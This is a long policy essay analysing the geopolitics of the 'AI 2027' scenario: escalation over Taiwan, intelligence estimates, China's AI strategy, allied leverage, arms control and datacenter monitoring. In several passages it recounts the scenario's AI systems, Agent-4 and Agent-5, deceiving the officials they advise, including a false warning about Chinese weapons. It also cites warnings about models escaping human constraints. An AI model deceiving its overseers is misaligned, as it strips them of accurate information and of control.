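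Taiwan is a likely place for a dangerous incident. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days until the two governments agreed on a carefully worded letter of regret. A similar collision in the autumn of 2027 might be harder to settle if each side expected the other to become unbeatable within months. Mueller is less worried about accidents. He thinks the historical evidence is strong that wars begin because leaders decide to fight, though an accident can still present them with that decision.

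China also claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and a war might start there even without an AI race. Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry, which includes its datacenters, to weaken or coerce it.

The oddest gap in the scenario is that China never issues an ultimatum. Governments in a crisis usually combine offers with threats. The General Secretary could have told the President that China would blockade Taiwan in two weeks unless OpenBrain stopped using Agent-4. A blockade might have come too late to stop superintelligence, as the calculation above suggests, but it would have endangered the American economy at once. The threat might have given the President a reason to worry, which he lacks when OpenBrain's leaders ask "Why stop when we are winning?" But it might also have angered him into moving faster, so a cautious Chinese leader would have a reason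 not to make it.

The later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* adds some of the missing steps of escalation, with an Iranian strike on a datacenter and nuclear warnings from Russia and China.

### Would the fighting stop?

There are good reasons to think the fight could stay limited. Leaders rarely take very large risks knowingly, and Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Cyberattacks on AI projects needn't kill anyone, and a government can pretend not to have noticed them. Both sides would know that a few nuclear weapons could do more harm than any delay in AI research.

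Physical attacks would be much harder to contain. No foreign state has openly bombed the American mainland since the Second World War, and a missile aimed at a datacenter there would cross one of the conspicuous lines that, in Schelling's account, help keep wars limited. The American public would probably demand retaliation against more than a Chinese datacenter.

Even cyberattacks could be hard to limit, because an attacker that couldn't be sure it had stopped every copy of the model would be tempted to attack again. The victim, expecting another attack, would be tempted to destroy the attacker's means of launching it. If the next cyberattack disrupted power or communications that the armed forces also used, the victim might think it was the start of a much larger war. Mueller considers small, deniable attacks the hardest to deter, and he warns governments not to try one unless they are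 ready for the other side to find out.

A fight is also more likely to stop if both leaders can claim to have gained something. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In the scenario, the General Secretary asks for a complete pause, under which the President would lose his lead. Neither leader proposes a smaller trade, such as a month's halt in work on Agent-5 in exchange for a Chinese withdrawal from the waters around Taiwan.

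## What would intelligence services know, and would leaders believe them?

Both governments in *AI 2027* know almost exactly how far DeepCent is behind OpenBrain: six months in mid-2026, two months in the autumn of 2027 and, in the race ending, three months in November. Nobody in the story questions these figures. In the race ending, the executives who want to keep using Agent-4 win the committee vote partly by pointing to the two-month gap. If the CIA had put the gap at between one and ten months, the safety researchers could have argued that a pause might use up only a small part of OpenBrain's lead.

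Real agencies would struggle to be so precise. By September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a one-month error in an estimate would amount to about four years of ordinary research.

### What the spies do

Spies in the scenario mainly steal technology. Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years, passing on research secrets before they help steal Agent-2. Through them, Beijing knows more about the company than most officials in Washington do, since only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. In August the Americans catch the last Chinese spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. By then Beijing has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4.

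The chapters before the two endings mention no American agent inside DeepCent. American analysts could still make a reasonable guess about DeepCent's progress, because they know which model China stole and when, and roughly how many chips it has. But they would miss any discovery that DeepCent's researchers made at their sealed site beside the Tianwan power plant.

*AI 2027* leaves out much of the work that intelligence services do. Analysts combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from human sources into an estimate, and say how confident they are in it. Warning officers look for signs that a rival is about to act. Counterintelligence officers look for spies and for false information that a rival has planted, but the scenario shows only the search for spies.

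Agencies also disagree with each other. Around 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles soon, while the Army and Navy expected far fewer. Satellite photographs largely settled the argument in 1961, when the agencies' joint estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, still recorded its disagreement. *AI 2027* describes no such disagreement among American agencies about DeepCent.

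### The bomb that left dust

In September 1949, American weather planes carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic bomb test, held secretly in Kazakhstan a few days earlier. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

An article on AI and nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point uses this episode to show how much harder AI would be to detect. Even with the dust as evidence, some senior American officials didn't believe that their monopoly was over, and colleagues had to bring them more proof. Harry Truman announced the Soviet explosion, yet soon after leaving office in January 1953 he said he wasn't convinced that the Russians had a working bomb.

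According to the Modern War Institute, neither side is likely to know when the other has crossed the threshold to superintelligence, or when a rival's AI has begun to improve itself. People might only gradually accept that they were dealing with AGI, especially if it didn't resemble human intelligence. CNAS also allows that AGI may not emerge at a single observable moment.

The article's other examples are Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised them in early 2025. DeepSeek shows that observers can misjudge a rival, but it is a mild case because the company published its models and anyone who doubted them could try them. If a government kept its best system secret, outsiders couldn't test it that way.

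### What could an analyst watch?

Each of the available signs would miss something important:

| Sign | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how much computing a country has | Smuggled chips, machines rented abroad, and what the chips are doing |
| Buildings and power use | Where the large datacenters are | Better algorithms running on the same machines |
| Staff | Well-known researchers who move or stop publishing | Research done by AI |
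| Published models | What companies are willing to release | Systems that companies keep for themselves |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Plans and internal test results | Anything the source can't see, or that the rival has faked |

Chips and datacenters are the most promising things for intelligence services to track. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that large datacenters are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can already estimate how much computing power a country has. But he argues that even an exact count wouldn't be enough to judge the country's AI capabilities, for three reasons. A company can use a datacenter in another country, as Chinese engineers reportedly did by flying abroad with suitcases full of hard drives. The same chips can also do many different jobs, and a better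 algorithm gets more out of each chip.

Developers may not need one enormous datacenter to train a model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work at Google DeepMind on distributed training, in which groups of machines train one model together without the very fast connections of a single datacenter. An analyst looking for the largest construction site might therefore look in the wrong place.

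The summer of 2027 in *AI 2027* would be especially hard to monitor from outside. In June, OpenBrain keeps improving its existing model instead of starting new giant training runs. Its research has sped up tenfold, but satellite images would show the same buildings as in May. Surveilling the staff wouldn't help much, because most of them can no longer contribute to the research.

Published models are the best evidence about China today. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, at least seven Chinese developers release the weights of highly capable models, so American testers can run them themselves. This evidence might disappear when it matters most, while AI is rapidly improving itself. Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that companies probably won't release many new models during that period because they would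 rather use their resources to go faster.

Test scores can mislead too. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmark-based definitions of AI were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate a large part of research, work alone for long periods, or affect a military outcome. Those are better questions, but an outsider would find them harder to answer.

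### Two analysts, one set of facts

Weak signs also leave room for honest disagreement. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret AGI project. Satellite images then show a huge new datacenter. The analyst puts the chance of seeing one at 90 percent if the project exists and 50 percent if it doesn't, since ordinary AI businesses need datacenters too. The analyst should then raise the estimate to only 17 percent.

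Then several famous researchers drop out of public view. If the analyst considers this six times as likely with a secret project as without one, the estimate rises to 55 percent. But a colleague who interprets each sign the same way and began at 1 percent reaches only 10 percent. A president would hear one adviser say the project probably exists and another say it probably doesn't, though neither had made a mistake.

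The rival can also plant misleading signs. It could hide a project by telling its researchers to keep publishing dull papers under their own names, or send them away to suggest a project that didn't exist. The Modern War Institute expects AI to make deception much easier, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed or imitating officials in a nuclear chain of command. Uncertainty about what is real could push governments into an arms race and more aggressive spying. It could also restrain them, because a leader who can't trust intelligence about the enemy's forces has less reason to think that a first strike would work.

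The one major deception in the race ending of *AI 2027* is Agent-5's 2028 warning about Chinese weapons. In reality several agencies would check such a claim against their own sources, but this would help only if their errors were independent. By then Agent-5 advises most senior officials. If every agency also used it to read satellite images and translate intercepted messages, they might all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. The scenario is plausible here, though it doesn't show the checks failing.

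American officials have hardly begun to decide how much evidence they would need before acting. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has suggested that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency work out what intelligence could justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on datacenters. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, made his suggestion sound closer to a plan. A Chinese analyst who read it would have to judge how seriously Washington took the idea.

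### Would it be safer to hurry?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A country arms to protect itself, its neighbors can't tell whether it means to attack, and they arm in response. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in private code and data, so they are more likely to assume the worst.

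Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long period of guessing. She would prefer that period to be short, as long as companies and governments are open enough for others to follow their progress through published tests, computing capacity and energy use. She also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. Leaders could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if both sides ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

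Kreps cites the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when each side knew little about the other, but this example partly weakens her argument. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, so the arrival of a new weapon didn't end the uncertainty. Kreps acknowledges that shared simulations also carry a risk, because leaders may treat a machine's forecast as neutral truth. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, leaders do this while the machines are lying to them.

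Brundage argues that speed itself will cause the disaster. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless someone seriously tries to prevent it. Companies already cut corners to keep up with each other. He writes that they used to hold back some new models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor does.

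He thinks governments will feel the same pressure. One danger he describes is a "flash war", in which automated weapons and warning systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting spreads before any leader understands it. The two sides in the Cold War had years to develop deterrence theory and learn how to talk to each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

A simple calculation shows how Kreps and Brundage differ. If the uncertain period carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophic war each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years but only 3 percent over three. Hurrying through the period in three years is then safer unless it adds more than about a 16 percent risk of some other disaster, such as losing control of a badly tested AI. But if a race makes governments so secretive and nervous that the yearly risk of war rises to 5 percent, hurrying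 is safer only if it adds less than about a 5 percent risk of another disaster.

Kreps's argument therefore depends on having both speed and openness, which she concedes is difficult because a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides could lose its advantage. Both are therefore tempted to hide. Brundage is more convincing as long as companies and governments are competing to be first, but Kreps is more persuasive about a slow, secret race, which would combine the dangers both describe.

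### Is China racing for AGI?

The whole plot of *AI 2027* depends on the judgment that China's leaders will commit fully to the AI race, as they do in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up".

Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman explain why this judgment matters in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, each calling for a different American policy.

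If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing, they think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If China isn't racing, such an effort is probably unnecessary, and the United States can more comfortably slow down for safety. A spy might find out whether Chinese leaders have decided to race, but not whether AI progress will level off, because nobody in Beijing knows that either.

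Most specialists who have looked at Chinese policy think China's government isn't racing for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an official report of President Xi Jinping's priorities, which stresses the use of AI in industry. The Wire China found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Spending plans also support this view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while Chinese companies play "a different game".

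Some Americans take this as a sign that China has settled for second place because it lacks chips. American Affairs suggests instead that the Chinese state may sincerely believe that spreading AI through the economy matters more than building the most advanced model. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts, because a government held back by a shortage of chips might start racing as soon as it had enough.

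The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an analyst who counts how often it appears in official documents may mistake a plan to improve factory software for an AGI program. Some Chinese companies are explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it is his company's goal.

The Chinese armed forces have also discussed AGI in the stronger sense. In January 2025 their official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published a long article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu used the English abbreviation "AGI" and expected it to transform war mainly by speeding up science.

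Rong and Hu agreed with Kreps that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but they thought it could also make leaders overconfident. They warned that people might overestimate an enemy's AGI because nobody had experience of it, and that striking first might come to look like the best defense. They also doubted that humans could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Their article shows that senior Chinese officers had thought about the dangers in *AI 2027* before its publication, but not that anyone had ordered an AGI program. Chinese military writing then turned to more practical uses of AI.

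Official Chinese statements in late 2026 emphasized controlling AI. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary comes to share that fear in November 2027. Beijing therefore seems to have grown worried about superintelligence without first making the all-out effort to build it that the scenario describes.

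*AI 2027* did better on the gap between the two countries. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and Chan said in written testimony in April of that year that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Published documents reveal little about secret military work, but what the scenario describes would be hard to hide because China's best researchers would eventually have to leave competing companies and move to one guarded site.

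Even if China is not racing to build AGI, it could start if the United States acts on the belief that it is. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Washington's concern about AGI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Two years later, a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. Chinese leaders might start sooner if they thought an American project was close to success.

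Governments have sometimes corrected beliefs like this. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defense officials in Washington and Beijing once held a suspicion "bordering on conviction" about each other's plans for AI and nuclear war. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

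### Stealing from AI companies

The scenario handles theft better than any other part of intelligence work. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Brundage lists earlier cases, including a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a Chinese national accused of stealing trade secrets from Google. He also cites RAND researchers who found that the leading companies were years from being able to stop a skilled foreign government.

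Some of the alarm goes beyond the evidence. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was alleged to have been the target of a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* discussed that case and local opposition to datacenters, which some people have linked to Chinese influence campaigns. It found no proof of a coordinated Chinese effort behind the two and warned against policies based on suspicion.

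*AI 2027* takes theft more seriously than many policy papers do. RAND's list of five problems does not include model theft, although other RAND researchers have studied it closely, and the scenario borrows their scale for rating a company's security. It also gives Chinese leaders a realistic choice about when to steal. They think they can probably steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They may miss a better model if they take Agent-1, but waiting risks letting security become too tight for them to steal anything.

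China waits for Agent-2 and steals it. In response, the White House puts military and intelligence officers on OpenBrain's security team, and six months later China loses its last source inside the company, a loss that gets little attention in the story. An intelligence chief in Beijing might have argued for leaving the model alone and continuing to watch.

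## What would allies and diplomats do?

In *AI 2027*, a spy inside OpenBrain is still sending research secrets to Beijing in May 2027, but the British government doesn't know what the company's newest models can do. In August the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3, to win their goodwill in case of a conflict. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-4. When the *New York Times* reveals Agent-4's existence in October, allied leaders realize that Washington has been placating them with obsolete models. They accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits.

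Allies then almost disappear from "AI 2027". The arguments before the Oversight Committee are about Agent-4 and China, and no ally threatens to do anything if the vote goes the wrong way. In the race ending, the rest of the world next appears in 2029, watching the arms buildup "in horror".

### What allies could withhold

Real allies could do more than hold summits, because the United States depends on them for several things it would need in an AI race.

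| What they could withhold | Who has it | How soon it would matter | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan | A year or more | The machines contain American parts |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Months | Both rely on American military support |
| Bases | Japan, Britain, Australia and others | At once, if the United States wants to attack | The host could lose its protection |
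| Intelligence | The Five Eyes partners | Months | They receive more than they supply |
| Customers | The European Union, Britain, Japan | Months | OpenBrain keeps its best models for itself |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other essential machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan, which has no formal alliance with the United States, makes the chips. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China at the US government's request, so both already have the legal authority to limit these exports.

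None of these four belongs to the Five Eyes, so the White House in *AI 2027* courts the allies that share intelligence with it and neglects those that could cut off its chip supply.

A chip embargo would work slowly because OpenBrain's existing datacenters would keep running. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be slow for the same reason. Losing customers would also hurt OpenBrain less by the autumn of 2027, when its most important work happens in-house, than in 2026, when it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing.

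Allies could affect a military operation quickly by refusing the use of their bases. If the US President wanted to bomb Chinese datacenters, he would probably want to use airfields in Japan, and the Japanese government could refuse. But a refusal might change the plan of attack without preventing it. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States invaded from the south less than three weeks later.

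### Would America's nuclear promise survive?

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States makes this promise to more than 30 countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

The promise has always been hard to believe, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities. Charles de Gaulle doubted that a US president would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the 1960s, thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel reassured. If he was right, allies will lose confidence in the promise long before it stops deterring an enemy.

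An American lead in AI could make allies more or less confident that the United States would defend them. If AI improved American missile defenses, defending an ally would be less dangerous, and the promise to do so would be easier to believe. But the ally must also trust that the United States still wants to keep that promise, and an American government that expected AI to make it dominant might feel less need for foreign bases and armies. The ally might also worry about being dragged into a war. Political scientists call these two fears abandonment and entrapment, and easing one often makes the other worse. For example, if Japan refused to let the United States attack China from its territory, it would be less likely to suffer Chinese retaliation, but the United States might also be less willing to defend it.

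Secrecy would add to both fears. If the United States hid its best AI from Britain, it might also be hiding from Japan a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. The Pentagon has such a plan in *AI 2027*, and American bases in Japan would be among China's first targets if the United States carried it out.

An ally that stopped trusting the United States could build its own nuclear weapons. In recent polls, about three-quarters of South Koreans support their country doing so. Building them would probably take too long to matter in *AI 2027*, but it might not if AI progress were five times slower. European allies could turn to Britain and France, which declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that both would respond to an extreme threat to Europe. France's force is more independent than Britain's, because British submarines carry American-made missiles from a stock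 shared with the US Navy.

British and French nuclear weapons would give those countries little influence over OpenBrain, because nobody would believe a threat to use them over an American company's research. But the weapons would make Britain and France harder for the United States to coerce, even if it had superintelligence and Fearon is right about retaliation.

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that allies might also reassure China. Beijing might feel safer if several countries developed AI together, even without China, as long as it thought the allies would restrain Washington. *AI 2027* leaves out this possibility, although the later scenario about competing AIs gives close allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee.

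### Why allies might do nothing

Allies rarely use their strongest means against the United States, because it can usually hurt them more than they can hurt it. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it did within weeks. Today the United States could stop supplying parts for Dutch chipmaking machines or cut off access to American AI. South Korea and Taiwan would also risk losing American protection against North Korea and China.

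Allies would also have trouble acting together. If the Netherlands alone stopped its exports, it would bear all of America's anger, while every country would share the benefit of a pause. The Dutch and the Japanese would each prefer the other to go first. European Union sanctions generally need the consent of all 27 members, so one government could block them.

Above all, the scenario gives allies little time. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Allies who learned the truth in October would have had about ten weeks to agree on a threat, make it and carry it out.

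The scenario is less convincing about why allied governments wait until October to demand answers. OpenBrain publicly announces in July that it has achieved AGI, and outside testers find that a version of its new public model could help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain's agreement with Britain covers models that it releases, so the AI Security Institute should also have had a chance to test this one beforehand. Allied governments might not have known about Agent-4, but they had good reason to demand answers in July.

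### Canada rehearses

At least one allied government was considering such futures before *AI 2027* appeared. On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They received a background paper beforehand and discussed it under rules that let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

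Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier. They chose five possible worlds in 2030 because each revealed a different danger, but did not claim that these were the most likely. In the table, ASI means artificial superintelligence.

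| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: today's abilities, with better control | Criminals and terrorists misuse AI | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
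| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: at least one that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The race ending of *AI 2027* looks like Hypercompetition to the people living through it but turns out to be Rogue ASI. The slowdown ending is close to Hyperpower, with the United States as the dominant country. American hawks would call that victory, but a workshop run by Canada, one of America's closest allies, listed Hyperpower as a risk of tyranny and recommended safeguards against control by "a single country or global faction". The Hyperpower scenario names no country, but Canadians would naturally have thought of the United States.

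The workshop's main conclusion was that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years. According to the report, it could come in as little as one or two. Participants proposed arms-control agreements, limits on AI in important military decisions, and agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, the last of these drawn from the idea of deterrence by sabotage. They also proposed that nobody build AGI until the global risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

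This is very different from the naive ally in *AI 2027* who is satisfied with access to an old model. But planning for a danger doesn't give Canada power over it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that the worst risks require cooperation among the governments that oversee the leading AI companies. If those governments won't cooperate yet, the two want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leaders could join later.

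At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar appeal, urging "middle powers" in general to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies with the largest datacenters.

In 1997 Canada led the negotiation of a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar AI treaty without the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would be even weaker, since most of its members would be promising not to build something they couldn't build anyway. It would have more force if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined and made their exports depend on it.

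### The offer the President refuses

In November 2027 of *AI 2027*, the President turns down China's offer of a pause, even though most Americans favor talks.

The refusal is historically believable. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Ronald Reagan huge cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine its research on space-based missile defense to the laboratory. Reagan refused because he wasn't willing to give up a technology he thought would make Americans safe. But the two governments kept talking, and Gorbachev later dropped that condition for one class of missiles. Fourteen months after Reykjavik, they signed a treaty eliminating that class. *AI 2027* leaves no time for a second attempt like this, because by January 2029, 14 months after the President's refusal, AIs are running both countries' military buildups.

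Arms control usually begins with smaller steps than a pause. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They first limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, and at first each side checked the other by satellite. A 1987 treaty let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory and examine what left it, without touring the production lines.

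A president also has to win over opponents at home. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Jimmy Carter signed a second strategic arms treaty in 1979 but stopped seeking approval after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. Barack Obama got a new arms treaty approved in 2010 only after promising to spend heavily on modernizing the weapons that remained. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can easily abandon it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

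None of the agreements in *AI 2027* faces a difficult vote. This omission matters less in 2029, because Agent-5 has by then been advising the most powerful members of Congress for more than a year. But in November 2027, even if the President had accepted the Chinese offer, senators who wanted to win the race could have delayed a treaty for months. He could have ordered an immediate pause himself, but Chinese leaders would have had to wonder how long it would last.

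### Why inspectors would have trouble with AI

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps collection that AI is in a "dead zone" where arms control agreements hardly ever work. Their explanation depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so a rival can count them from a distance. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology is a small part of the economy. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can let inspectors in without revealing many other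 secrets.

The same AI system might plan deliveries for a shop or attacks by a drone swarm. To find out which, inspectors might have to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it. That access could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets far beyond anything the agreement covered. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail for the most advanced general-purpose models. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss such an inspectorate.

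They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognize. A robot warship needs no cabins, kitchens or bridge, so it could be a cargo vessel with hidden missile launchers.

The dead-zone argument is strong against a treaty that allows civilian AI and bans military AI, but weaker against one that limits all large AI systems regardless of purpose. An inspector enforcing a cap on computing power would need to know how many chips a country was running, but not whether it was using them to plan deliveries or attacks. Under such a limit, both countries would give up civilian benefits as well as military ones. The pause that the General Secretary proposes would be an agreement of this second kind.

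### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading countries and companies to keep AI's military uses recognizable, rather than limit AI itself. They call this group a cartel because its members would set rules that favored themselves and impose stricter ones on outsiders. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports and kept India out of much of that trade until 2008.

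The members might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and explain its decisions in terms people can follow. Auditors would check for these features. The rules would spread through alliances, because a country that wanted advanced military AI or a security guarantee would have to accept them.

Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence that governments can create such distinctions comes from rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles in much the same way. Then armed forces moved missiles into underground silos to protect them, while civilian programs kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground because those rockets could lift more. By the 1970s outsiders could easily tell the two apart, although nobody had made the changes for that purpose.

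Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if it shut them out of regulated markets. Governments also buy a lot of AI, and a company outside the cartel might lose those sales.

A watermark can show that a system is military, but the lack of one doesn't show that a system is civilian, because a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Auditors would then have to inspect supposedly civilian systems, which brings back the problem of exposing secrets. The rocket example avoids this problem because each side had its own reasons for the difference, such as using silos to protect its missiles. A watermark has no such benefit for the weapon that carries it.

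Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialized factories, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. But advanced chips do depend on specialized factories, and only one company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. DeepSeek's success shows that a restricted country can still build good models, but not that it can keep up in computing power. A cartel that included the Netherlands and Taiwan would have more control over its rivals than Vaynman and Volpe suggest.

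Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if no country can keep a secret lead for long, cheating can't bring a large advantage, and the first country to reach AGI can't eliminate its rivals. They also assume that most breakthroughs will be public, because companies will want to sell them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hides its best models, and both governments think a lead of months could be decisive. The cartel would fail there by Vaynman and Volpe's own reasoning. It also wouldn't address the main danger, since Agent-4 is a civilian company's research system and would need no military watermark.

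### Can anyone watch the datacenters?

In *AI 2027*, American diplomats note that large datacenters "are hard to miss". In the scenario, AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide in 2026. A secret site with 1 percent of that would need 380 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes, and would give off nearly all of it as heat. Since few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could also count the chips as they leave the factory, much as the Americans monitored Soviet missiles, and then check that each chip had arrived at a declared datacenter.

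Inspectors could learn something about what the chips were doing without reading the models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are training. The owner would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the fingerprints matched. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but both sides would have to trust the machine that repeated the calculation.

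Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the country uses only 0.1 percent, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

Random checks can't find chips that a country never declared, such as smuggled ones. Better algorithms are a larger problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give an example where the computing power needed to train a given model halves with each year of ordinary algorithmic progress, and perhaps 5 to 10 halvings are possible before progress levels off. If a treaty banned training runs on more than 100,000 chips because a dangerous model needs that many, the same model would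 need about 3,100 chips after 5 halvings and about 100 after 10, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

At a normal pace of algorithmic progress, inspectors would have 5 to 10 years to tighten the limit. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, which would leave them 5 to 10 weeks. Monitoring datacenters therefore looks practical if governments start before AI takes over AI research, and much less so afterward. A treaty could also restrict the research itself, but inspectors couldn't monitor that by satellite.

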